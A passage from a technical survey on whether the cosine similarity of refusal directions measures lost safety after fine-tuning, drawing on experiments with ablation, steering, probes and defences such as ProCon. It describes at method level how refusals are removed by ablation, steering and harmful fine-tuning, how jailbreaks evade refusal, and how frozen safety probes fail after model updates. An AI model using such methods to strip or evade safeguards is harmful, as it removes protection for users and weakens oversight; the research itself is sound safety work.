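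These results are hard to reconcile with those from Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also used a token after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues' account predicts that benign refusals lie closer to HR than to BC. But the cosine between BR − BC and HR − BC was 0.10, so the BR average could be closer to HR only if it were more than five times as far from BC as HR is. The studies used different models and prompts, and the Gemma measurements came from one layer and the second-to-last token. Until someone runs both analyses on the same model, it is unsafe to assume that a direction from the end of the prompt mostly represents refusal.

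### How the relation changes with depth

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this cosine layer by layer in newer models, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply only at the end.

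The two directions in this comparison come from the same harmful and harmless prompts and differ only in the token position at which they are extracted. A low cosine similarity means that the harmful–harmless difference changes between the two tokens, but it isn't enough to show that one direction represents harmfulness and the other refusal. The evidence for that comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

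Chua and colleagues also extracted directions from the model's answers. They collected refusals of harmful prompts, then used directional ablation to make the model comply with the same prompts. Subtracting the compliant answers from the refusals gave the refusal direction (HR − HC), and subtracting answers to benign prompts from the compliant answers gave the harmfulness direction (HC − BC). The refusal contrast is cleaner because both sides used the same requests, so their topic and wording cancelled out. The cosine between the two directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27 in Llama, but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen.

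Tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, show that a direction's label can be misleading. Successful jailbreaks that cast the model as a character without rules kept a high projection on Llama's harmfulness direction and a low one on its refusal direction, as expected. But successful jailbreaks that reworded the request had a low projection on the harmfulness direction and a high one on the refusal direction, even though the model complied.

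### What changes when a model stops refusing

Using the same prompts in both checkpoints controls for topic and wording, but fine-tuning can move prompts from one cell to another. The original model refuses most of the harmful prompts, so the extracted vector is close to HR − BC. If fine-tuning removes refusal, the model answers these prompts, and the same procedure gives HC − BC. The first vector contains **H** + **R** and the second only **H**. A researcher who computes the cosine between these two "refusal directions" may be comparing a mixed direction with a harmfulness direction.

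The effect on the score depends on how large **R** is. The values below hold if **H** and **R** are perpendicular, fine-tuning changes neither, and the original model refuses every harmful prompt.

| Harmful prompts still refused | **R** a third as long as **H** | **R** as long as **H** | **R** twice as long as **H** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

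A model that has stopped refusing entirely could score anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, even if it still represents harm in the same way. If a model lost only half its refusals, its score would barely change in any column.

If the original model answers enough harmful prompts, the researcher can roughly estimate what the score would be if fine-tuning only stopped the refusals. The estimate is the cosine between the original model's HR − BC and HC − BC directions. For Gemma, the cosine of 0.47 between HR − BC and HR − HC implies an estimate of 0.87 if HR − HC is half as long as HR − BC, and 0.51 if they are equally long.

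### Sorting prompts by behaviour

A researcher could extract each direction only from harmful prompts that the model refuses and benign prompts that it answers, but the prompts would then differ between checkpoints. Those that a weakened model still refuses are probably the most blatant, so the score would partly compare blatant requests with ordinary ones. Using only the harmful prompts that both checkpoints refuse would avoid this, but few may remain. At the 75.4% attack success rate that Guo and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, about 31 of 128 harmful prompts would remain, which would cut kappa to about a quarter in the fine-tuned checkpoint. None would remain for the Llama-3 8B checkpoint that Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples.

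*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) chooses among candidate refusal directions without reading the model's answers. A direction ranks higher if adding it makes harmless activations resemble harmful ones and removing it makes harmful activations resemble harmless ones. This is useful for models whose answers give no clear signal, but the criterion is based on harmful and harmless prompts, not refused and answered ones.

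Siu and colleagues applied it to five weakly aligned models. Three had lost their refusals through ablation, and hobbyists had fine-tuned the other two to comply with everything. In such models most harmful prompts belong in the HC cell, so the difference of means should mostly represent harm. Adding the selected direction lowered attack success rates by 10–20%, with little effect on harmless requests. Adding more of it worked less predictably. Doubling the amount returned one of the fine-tuned models to about its starting level of harmful compliance, and doubling or tripling it made the ablated Gemma model comply with more harmful requests than it did without intervention. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal may not be linear in these models or that a difference of means fails to capture it. Another possible explanation, which their experiment didn't test, is that the vector mostly represents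 harm.

In another experiment, they used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to make models refuse everything. The contrast was HR − BR, which again had a difference in harm but little or none in refusal. For Qwen2.5-72B, ablating the resulting direction gave an attack success rate of 17%, compared with 89% for the direction extracted from normal prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, switching from the normal-prompt direction to this one raised the rate from 63% to 84% with the same kind of ablation, but lowered it from 84% to 43% with a variant that preserves the average harmless projection. A contrast with little or no difference in refusal therefore yields a vector that controls refusal in some cases but not in others.

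A better design would use the same harmful prompts in both the HR and HC cells of each checkpoint, as Chua and colleagues did with ablation. If a checkpoint no longer refuses, the researcher would have to induce refusals, perhaps with a system prompt. The resulting direction would include the effect of the added instructions, which the researcher could estimate by giving the model instructions of similar length on another subject.

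### Reading a high or low cosine

The same score supports different conclusions depending on what each vector contains:

| Vector before and after | High cosine | Low cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in both | The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in the same way; it may or may not refuse | The representation of harm has changed; refusal may be intact |
| Refusal in both | Refused and answered prompts still differ in the same direction | The refusal signal has moved; later layers may still respond to it |
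| Mixed before, harmfulness after | The refusal part was small, or it pointed the same way as harm | The refusal part has gone; the harm part may not have moved |
| Topic or wording in both | The model still represents the subjects of the prompts in the same way | Training changed how it represents those subjects |

People often infer from a high cosine that safety is intact. The first row matters most for that inference, because models can still separate harmful from harmless requests after they stop refusing. The third row describes the comparison a researcher is most likely to make by accident.

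Where one direction represents both harmfulness and refusal, the distinction between them may not matter for the score. Llama-3.1-8B provides some support for this, since its harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12, the same layer that Arditi and colleagues' search chose in the closely related Llama-3 8B. Fine-tuning can also make the two directions more similar. HARC, which trains a model so that harmful prompts activate both, did this in the trained layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered the average attack success rate across four kinds of jailbreak from 43% to 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate to 16%, but it more than doubled refusals of benign XSTest prompts, while HARC reduced them.

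If **H** and **R** point the same way at some layer, the cosine is less informative about refusal there. Losing **R** would shorten the vector from **H** + **R** to **H** without turning it, so the cosine would stay at 1 however many refusals the model had lost. A researcher would have to look for the loss in the vector's length instead.

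## How refusal can disappear while the direction stays the same

Shortening the refusal vector is one of five ways fine-tuning can remove refusal while leaving the cosine at or near 1. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, change the later layers that turn the signal into a refusal, or change what the model does at tokens after the measured one. Finally, the direction may have represented harmfulness rather than refusal from the start, in which case the model can stop refusing without the direction changing.

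### A threshold example

Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection on the refusal direction is above 1. Before fine-tuning, harmful prompts have an average projection of 6 and harmless prompts have an average of −4.

| What fine-tuning changes | Harmful average | Harmless average | Refusal starts at | Cosine | Average harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
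| The direction shortens | −1 | −4 | 1 | 1 | Answered |
| Both classes shift by −6 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 1 | Answered |
| Later layers need a stronger signal | 6 | −4 | 8 | 1 | Answered |
| Later tokens | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 | Refused at first, then answered |
| Refusal, when the direction represents harm | 6 | −4 | No fixed value | 1 | Answered |

A single threshold is a simplification, but it has some support. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, uses it as a local approximation. Among harmless requests that sounded harmful, those that projected further along the refusal direction needed a larger change before Llama-2-7b-chat would answer them.

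### A shorter direction

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it stays at 1 however much fine-tuning shortens the difference of means. How much refusal the model loses depends on which average moves. In the table, the harmless average stays at −4 and the gap shrinks from 10 to 3, so the harmful average falls from 6 to −1. If both averages had instead moved equally toward their midpoint of 1, the same gap would put the harmful average at 2.5, still above the threshold.

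Individual prompts vary around these averages. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the original model refuses 99% of harmful prompts. When only the harmful average moves, this rate falls to 16%. When both averages move toward the midpoint, the model still refuses 77% of harmful prompts, but it also refuses 23% of harmless ones. The cosine is 1 and the length is 3 in both cases, so a researcher also needs the two projections to tell them apart.

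The refusal direction in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's fine-tuned Mistral-7B became 28% shorter, but it also rotated. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* reports less rotation after quantization. In the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine was 0.965 and prompts' projections averaged 93% of their original size. This ratio is based on the size of each prompt's projection, not the gap between the classes, so a shift toward zero could also have lowered it. These measurements show that the direction can shorten in fine-tuned models, but not that shortening alone removed refusal while the direction stayed the same.

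### A common shift

Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector **s** to the activation of every prompt, harmful or harmless, at the measured layer and token:

$$\mathbf{h}_t(x) = \mathbf{h}_0(x) + \mathbf{s}$$

Averaging over each class adds **s** to both averages. Writing these averages as **μ**⁺ for harmful prompts and **μ**⁻ for harmless ones, the new difference of means is

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (\boldsymbol{\mu}_0^{+} + \mathbf{s}) - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_0^{-} + \mathbf{s}) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_0^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0^{-} = \mathbf{r}_0$$

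The two vectors are identical, so they have equal lengths and a cosine of exactly 1. Using more prompts would not reveal the shift. A standardized or whitened cosine would not reveal it either, as long as both checkpoints use the same weights, because these scores also depend only on the two differences.

What does change is the projection. Every prompt moves along the old direction by

$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{r}_0}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_0 \rVert}$$

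In the example, the shift is −6. The average for harmful prompts falls from 6 to 0, below the threshold of 1. If every harmful prompt sits exactly at that average, the model refuses none of them, but with a standard deviation of 2 it would still refuse 31%. A shift of +6 would instead raise the average for harmless prompts to 2, so the model would refuse the average harmless request too. A cosine of 1 is therefore compatible with either a model that answers everything or one that refuses everything.

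The shift can differ from prompt to prompt. The difference of means changes only by the average movement of harmful prompts minus the average movement of harmless ones, so it stays the same when these averages match, even if individual prompts move a lot.

Regressing the new projections on the old ones would reveal the shift. In the example, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −6, whereas uniform shrinkage gives a slope below 1.

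Adding a steering vector to the activations can change refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B against refusal at layer 27, and the attack success rate on 30 harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%. If the same vector were added for harmless requests, both sets of activations would shift equally, so the refusal direction at that layer would not change.

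There is also evidence that fine-tuning produces such shifts. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as consistently choosing risky or safe options. They trained a single layer and recorded the vector that LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so LoRA was adding roughly the same direction at these tokens, though possibly with the sign reversed at some. Cosine also doesn't measure length. If the added vector were longer for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, it would not fully cancel.

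*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. For each model, the researchers averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this average change to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt was unrelated. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, so shifts shared across inputs may be smaller after broader fine-tuning.

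Neither study measured refusal. They make a common shift a realistic possibility, but don't show that one caused a model to stop refusing.

A shift that is the same for every prompt at one layer may differ between prompts at later layers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only if a trigger phrase appeared, a constant vector was enough to produce this behaviour, because later layers processed it differently depending on the prompt. The cosine could therefore be 1 at the layer with the shift and lower at later layers.

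### Ranking prompts and applying a fixed threshold

Shifting every projection by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. Researchers often measure this ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The shift can still change how a fixed threshold classifies prompts, because that depends on the projections' actual values.

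Varshney demonstrated this with artificial scores. Shifting them all by the same amount left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal had weakened relative to the noise, refitting recovered only 17–37% of the loss.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same pattern in models that had stopped refusing. They used LoRA to fine-tune six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples each. The models refused at least 91% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterward.

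For each original model, a linear probe was trained to tell 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones by the activation at the last token. The same probe was then applied, unchanged, to the fine-tuned version. Six models, four layers and three training runs gave 72 cases. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so it usually still ranked the prompts well. But with its original threshold, it was at most 60% accurate in 49 cases, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

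The movement is also in the same direction as in the example. On a second test with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a probe that called every prompt harmless would have an accuracy of 0.33. With the old threshold, the probe's accuracy was between 0.33 and 0.39 in several cases. Since it still ranked the prompts well, it must have been classifying almost all the harmful ones as harmless.

The AUROC values are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.834 to 0.846. The probe failed to beat it in five of the 72 cases. Lee and colleagues also trained the probe on the same prompts they used to test it. On new prompts, the probe's AUROC in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word-only classifier.

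Ordinary model updates can also shift scores. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that one update raised the share of harmless prompts above a fixed threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of their 18 comparisons. Updates don't always preserve ranking, however. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often made old probes unreliable, while quantization mostly did not.

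None of these results establishes a pure common shift. A probe's score can also fall because harmful prompts moved further than harmless ones, which would change the difference of means. Lee and colleagues tried resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts. After a pure shift, this should restore most of the accuracy, but it helped in many cases and made some worse.

### What restoring the original activations reveals

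Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the fine-tuned model could still produce a refusal. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire activation with the original's, for the prompt and each new token of the answer. The layers above then ran with their fine-tuned weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at layer 12 of 32 restored almost no refusals. At layer 15 the refusal rate rose to between 0.77 and 0.91, and at layer 18 it was at least 0.90, close to the original rate. Activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the result did not come from the replacement procedure alone. The fine-tuned layers above 15 could evidently still turn the original activations into a refusal, so the problem was already present in the activations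 they received after fine-tuning.

The same method can test whether fine-tuning shifted the activations for every prompt by the same vector. If it did, the differences between the original and fine-tuned activations would all lie along one direction, and restoring the component along it should bring refusal back. Lee and colleagues found the direction that accounted for most of the difference across 40 harmful prompts and restored only that component.

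| Model and layer | Refusal after restoring everything | Refusal after restoring one direction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

A common shift could explain the loss of refusal in OLMo-2-13B. It can't be the whole explanation at the tested layers of Llama or Yi, where the important differences lay along more than one direction. The OLMo result is not conclusive, because the prompts may have moved by different amounts along the same line. All 40 prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether harmless prompts moved with them.

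Restoring the old refusal direction was less effective than restoring the full activation. In Llama, the best of several attempts to add the direction back raised the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one attempt raised the refusal rate to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original had refused.

### Later layers that no longer respond

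The activation at a given layer depends only on the layers below it. If fine-tuning changes only the layers above, every prompt's activation at the measured layer stays the same. The direction, its length and all the projections are also unchanged, but the rest of the model may need a stronger signal before it refuses, or may no longer respond to the signal at all. In the example, raising the threshold from 1 to 8 has this effect.

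A simple formula shows why behaviour alone can't distinguish this from a common shift. Suppose that later layers compute a refusal score *z* from the projection *p*, and the model refuses when *z* is positive:

$$z = g\,p - b$$

In the original model, *g* = 1 and *b* = 1, so harmful prompts with *p* = 6 get a score of 5. A common shift that changes *p* to 0 lowers the score to −1. Raising *b* to 7 or lowering *g* to 0 gives the same score but leaves *p* at 6, so only the projections show whether the shift took place.

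To test a proposed defence, Lee and colleagues kept the lowest 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and fine-tuned only the upper 14. Activations in the fixed layers stayed bit-for-bit identical to the original model's, but the refusal rate fell from at least 0.92 to at most 0.01. Refusal directions extracted from the original and fine-tuned models at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found the direction in the closely related Llama-3 8B, would therefore have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, even though the fine-tuned model almost never refuses.

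Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at layer 18, 21 or 24 did not restore refusal. Refusal returned only when the replacement was made at layer 27 or 28, which confirmed that the upper layers were responsible. This test is useful when the direction looks intact at a given layer, because if the original activations at that layer no longer lead to a refusal, the problem lies above it.

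The other five models also used almost no standard refusal phrases when Lee and colleagues kept their lower layers fixed during training. But a missing refusal phrase doesn't always mean compliance. Across the six models, 30% of answers contained no standard refusal but a separate classifier still rated them safe, compared with 7% after unrestricted training. Many of these answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical. In Llama, though, the classifier rated 89–92% of answers unsafe, so most of its lost refusals had become harmful answers.

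This establishes that later layers can cause the loss by themselves when training changes only those layers. When training could change every layer of the same model, restoring the activations at layer 15 was enough to bring refusal back. These results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes the loss mainly through the later layers.

### Changes after the measured token

Each token in a standard transformer receives information only from the tokens before it, so the answer cannot affect a refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt. A fine-tuned model might therefore keep the original direction and projections there, start to refuse, and then comply a few words later.

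Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful programming examples and found that it then complied with requests it had previously refused. They tested it on 110 harmful requests and estimated how likely it was to open each answer with a refusal.

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusals that turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
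| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 answers, 83 began as refusals but went on to provide harmful content. More than two-thirds of the answers did this even for the requests most likely to get a refusal opening. A test based on only the first few words would have counted these answers as refusals.

Defence experiments with SafeHold also suggest that later tokens matter. One version kept the model's predictions for the first token of the answer close to the original model's and trained the model on the first token of a refusal. Its average attack success rate across five models was 61.7%. Training on the complete refusal as well lowered the average to 23.1%.

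In the main experiments, which used general harmful examples instead of programming ones, the undefended fine-tuned models rarely opened with a refusal. The later-token explanation can't account for these models, because their first prediction had already changed.

A researcher can look for a change in later tokens by giving both checkpoints the same harmful prompt followed by the same partial refusal, then comparing their activations and next-word predictions at each token. Lee and colleagues replaced activations in both the prompt and the answer, so their experiments don't isolate this effect. Replacing activations in the prompt alone would show whether the original activations there are enough to sustain a refusal.

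Refusals that turn into compliance clearly occur in fine-tuned models. But the rotation angles Tian and colleagues report come from the main experiments, so the direction at the end of the prompt may also have changed in the model trained on programming examples.

### A direction that represented harmfulness all along

If fine-tuning removes only the refusal component **R** from a direction that also has a perpendicular harmfulness component **H**, the cosine between the old and new directions is

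$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{H} \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert \mathbf{H} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{R} \rVert^2}}$$

If **R** is a tenth as long as **H**, losing **R** completely turns the direction by less than 6 degrees, for a cosine of 0.995. If the direction had no refusal component to begin with, the cosine stays at exactly 1.

There is good evidence that information about harm survives when refusal disappears. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction was largely unchanged. Latent Guard, a detector they built on this signal, still worked after such training. On their project page, they report that the training also had little effect on the model's internal refusal signal, but in the conference abstract they claim this only for harmfulness. If the refusal signal also survived, losing a refusal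 component would not be enough to explain the change in behaviour, and later layers or tokens would be more likely causes.

Models can also represent harm without having learned to refuse. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three pretrained base models, using the same prompts and chat formatting as for the safety-trained versions. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained ones. Most of the ability to separate the prompts therefore came from pretraining, and safety training added 0.026 to 0.043 to AUROC.

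Bosco and Srinivasan found something similar in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety training. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model rarely refused. Strengthening its supposed refusal direction slightly changed nothing, and strengthening it further made the text incoherent without producing refusals.

A comparison with the pretrained base model can help interpret a high cosine. The researcher extracts a direction from the base model with the same prompts and computes its cosine with the original model's direction. If that cosine is 0.95 and the fine-tuned model's is also 0.95, the fine-tuned model's score may reflect something that existed before the model learned to refuse.

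There is thus good evidence that fine-tuned models retain information about harmfulness, but how much this contributes to a high cosine similarity varies.

### Decodable information and a stable direction

Information about harm can survive fine-tuning even if the harmfulness direction doesn't. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples and trained new probes on activations from before and after fine-tuning. In the later layers, the probes for the fine-tuned models had an AUROC above 0.97. The same models complied with 97–98% of harmful requests in one benchmark.

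The harmfulness direction rotated most in Llama-3.1-8B (69 degrees) and Llama-3.2-3B (72 degrees), yet these were two of the three models with successful probes. The probes could succeed despite the rotation because Tian and colleagues trained a separate one for each checkpoint, and a new probe can use whichever direction now separates the prompts. Its success shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the activations, but not that the direction is stable.

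Some of the measured rotation may be sampling error, since Tian and colleagues estimated each direction from only 48 harmful and 48 harmless prompts. If the separation per dimension were the same as Varshney measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, two estimates of the same direction, each from a new sample of prompts, would typically differ by 10 to 19 degrees. The error could be larger in Tian and colleagues' estimates, because their harmful and harmless prompts both came from a cybersecurity dataset and may have been harder to tell apart than AdvBench and Alpaca prompts.

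A probe kept from the original model is a stricter test than a new one, but it can also succeed after a large rotation. The table reuses the threshold example, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The old probe scores prompts by their projection on the old direction, with a threshold of 1.

| Change | Cosine | AUROC, new probe | AUROC, old probe | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
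| None | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Common shift of −6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65% |
| Gap shrinks from 10 to 3, harmless average fixed | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 58% |
| Rotation of 69° around the midpoint | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 81% |

After a rotation of 69 degrees, the gap along the old direction is still 3.6, which is enough for the old probe to rank 90% of harmful–harmless pairs correctly. Many of the AUROC values that Lee and colleagues obtained with their old probes could therefore occur with a large rotation or with none. In this example, the old threshold also does better after the rotation, where the cosine is 0.36, than after the common shift, where it is 1.

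## Whether the score tracks refusal across fine-tuned models

A cosine of 1 can accompany a complete loss of refusal, but the score could still be a useful indicator if such cases are rare in practice. One reason to expect it to be useful is the idea that rotation of the direction causes the loss. The argument has four premises:

1. The refusal direction controls whether the original model refuses.
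2. Fine-tuning rotates that direction.
3. The fine-tuned model refuses less often.
4. Training that limits the rotation preserves refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' ablation experiments support premise 1. Several studies have observed both the rotation and the loss of refusal, but they show only that the two occur together. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which describes an intervention. The strongest evidence for that premise comes from Du and colleagues' training method, ProCon.

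### The evidence from ProCon

The drift that Du and colleagues observed came from LoRA training on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. It was always strong in the layers nearest the output, so they suspected it was weakening refusal.

ProCon tests this by penalising changes in the projections on the old direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \left| \hat{\mathbf{r}}_0^{(l)} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t,j}^{(l)} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}_0^{(l)} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{0,j}^{(l)} \right|$$

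Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_0^{(l)}$ is the original model's refusal direction at layer *l*, scaled to length 1, and *j* indexes the tokens of each training answer. With a moderate penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2), the model could still learn its task. A strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) preserved more refusals but hindered learning.

Another version applied a strong penalty only during a warm-up, followed by the usual ten passes of training without it. The Llama models needed about four warm-up passes and Qwen2 about sixteen. A final version added 1,000 safety examples, which roughly halved the warm-up.

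The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
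| Strong penalty in warm-up | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

Every version of ProCon lowered the attack success rate with almost no loss of accuracy, although the moderate penalty lowered it only slightly for Llama 3. The penalty also moved the cosine closer to 1 in all three models, especially in the deeper layers. The version with both the warm-up and the safety examples had the least drift and the lowest attack success rates. When the training data for Llama 2 included 100 harmful examples, this version had an attack success rate of 15.2%, compared with 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

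### What the penalty holds in place

ProCon constrains the projections of activations onto the old refusal direction, but these don't determine the cosine between the old and new directions. If fine-tuning leaves every projection unchanged but also separates harmful from harmless prompts along a perpendicular direction, by the same distance as along the old one, the penalty is zero but the cosine falls to 0.71. If fine-tuning instead shifts all the activations equally along the old direction, the penalty is large but the cosine stays at 1.

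The penalty therefore discourages common shifts and shortening as well as some rotations, so the smaller rotation under ProCon could be a side effect. *RefusalGuard* treats these as separate mechanisms, measuring both how far harmful prompts have moved away from the model's refusal-related directions and how far those directions have changed.

The penalty could also work simply by keeping the model closer to its starting point. An equally strong penalty on projections along a random direction would be a natural control, but Du and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, timing and layers, not its direction. The penalty was less effective when they applied it only to the last layer, with an attack success rate of 48.3% in Llama 2, compared with 28.8% when they applied it to all layers. They would expect this if the refusal direction forms gradually through the network, but a general restraint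 on the model would also work better at more layers.

The simplest version of this objection has a reasonable reply. The penalised models learned the reasoning task as well as the others, so they did not keep their refusals by learning less. The benefit of the warm-up also lasted through ten passes without a penalty, and keeping a light penalty during those passes made no consistent difference. Adding safety examples to ProCon further reduced both the drift and the attack success rate, which fits the idea that a steadier direction protects refusal.

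These results make it unlikely that ProCon works only by slowing training. But every version that reduced the attack success rate also reduced the drift, so the results don't separate rotation from the other possible causes. That would take an experiment that changes refusal without changing the rotation much, or the reverse.

### Similar rotations, opposite behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide such a comparison in their three-task experiment, which they ran on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 5,000 examples per task. One condition trained on the task examples alone. The others added the same 500 safety examples, 350 pairing a harmful request with a refusal and 150 pairing a benign request with a helpful answer. These conditions trained the model to match the supplied safety answers, the original model's output scores on the safety examples (distillation), or both.

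The 112 harmless prompts used to extract each direction came from XSTest and resembled unsafe requests, which should reduce the influence of alarming vocabulary. The direction was taken from layer 16 at the last token in every Mistral checkpoint, and from layer 12 at the fifth token from the end in every Llama checkpoint.

Behaviour was measured on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and 500 benign requests from OR-Bench-hard that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. The values below are averages over three task orders. The last column shows the share of refusals that disappeared when the checkpoint's own refusal direction was ablated.

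| | Cosine with original | Attack success rate | Benign requests refused | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | |
| Original model | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% | None (refusals rose) |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
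| Original model | 1 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Supplied answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
| Distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

In Mistral, the cosine could not show which of two fine-tuned models had lost its refusals. Training on the tasks alone turned the refusal direction by almost the same angle as training on the tasks with the supplied answers, but the first model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%.

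Models with similarly high cosines can also have very different attack success rates. Distillation and the combined method left Mistral's refusal direction within 13 and 16 degrees of the original, respectively, but their attack success rates were 46.7% and 7.1%. In both models, the condition with the lowest cosine had the lowest attack success rate.

The number of training steps does not explain gaps this large. Training on the tasks alone used fewer updates than the other conditions, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a control with the same number. Its attack success rate was within about three points of the original run. The contrast between supplied answers and distillation also held when they repeated one task order with three random seeds, and when they tested on three other sets of harmful requests. They did not test attacks designed for these models.

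Fine-tuning can strengthen refusal without improving a model's judgement about what to refuse. The original Mistral model refused 13% of the benign OR-Bench requests, while the one with the supplied answers refused two-thirds. Fine-tuning may also have shifted all of its activations toward refusal, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not report the projections that could show this.

A high cosine means only that the fine-tuned model's refusal direction resembles the original model's. The original Mistral complied with half the harmful requests, and distillation preserved both its refusal direction and much of this compliance. The original Llama had an attack success rate of 5.8%, so staying close to it meant keeping a low attack success rate and a tendency to refuse benign requests.

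The cosine does not reliably track the size of a change in a model's behaviour, whether towards more refusal or less. In Mistral, the combined method lowered the attack success rate by 45 points and raised refusals of benign requests by 47.5 points, yet the cosine was 0.960.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments also seem to weaken Du and colleagues' argument about safety examples. In those experiments, learning the supplied answers did not stabilize the refusal direction unless distillation also limited how much the model changed. The more stable direction in ProCon may likewise depend on the penalty, while the safety examples restore refusal by some other means.

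### A direction that no longer controls refusal

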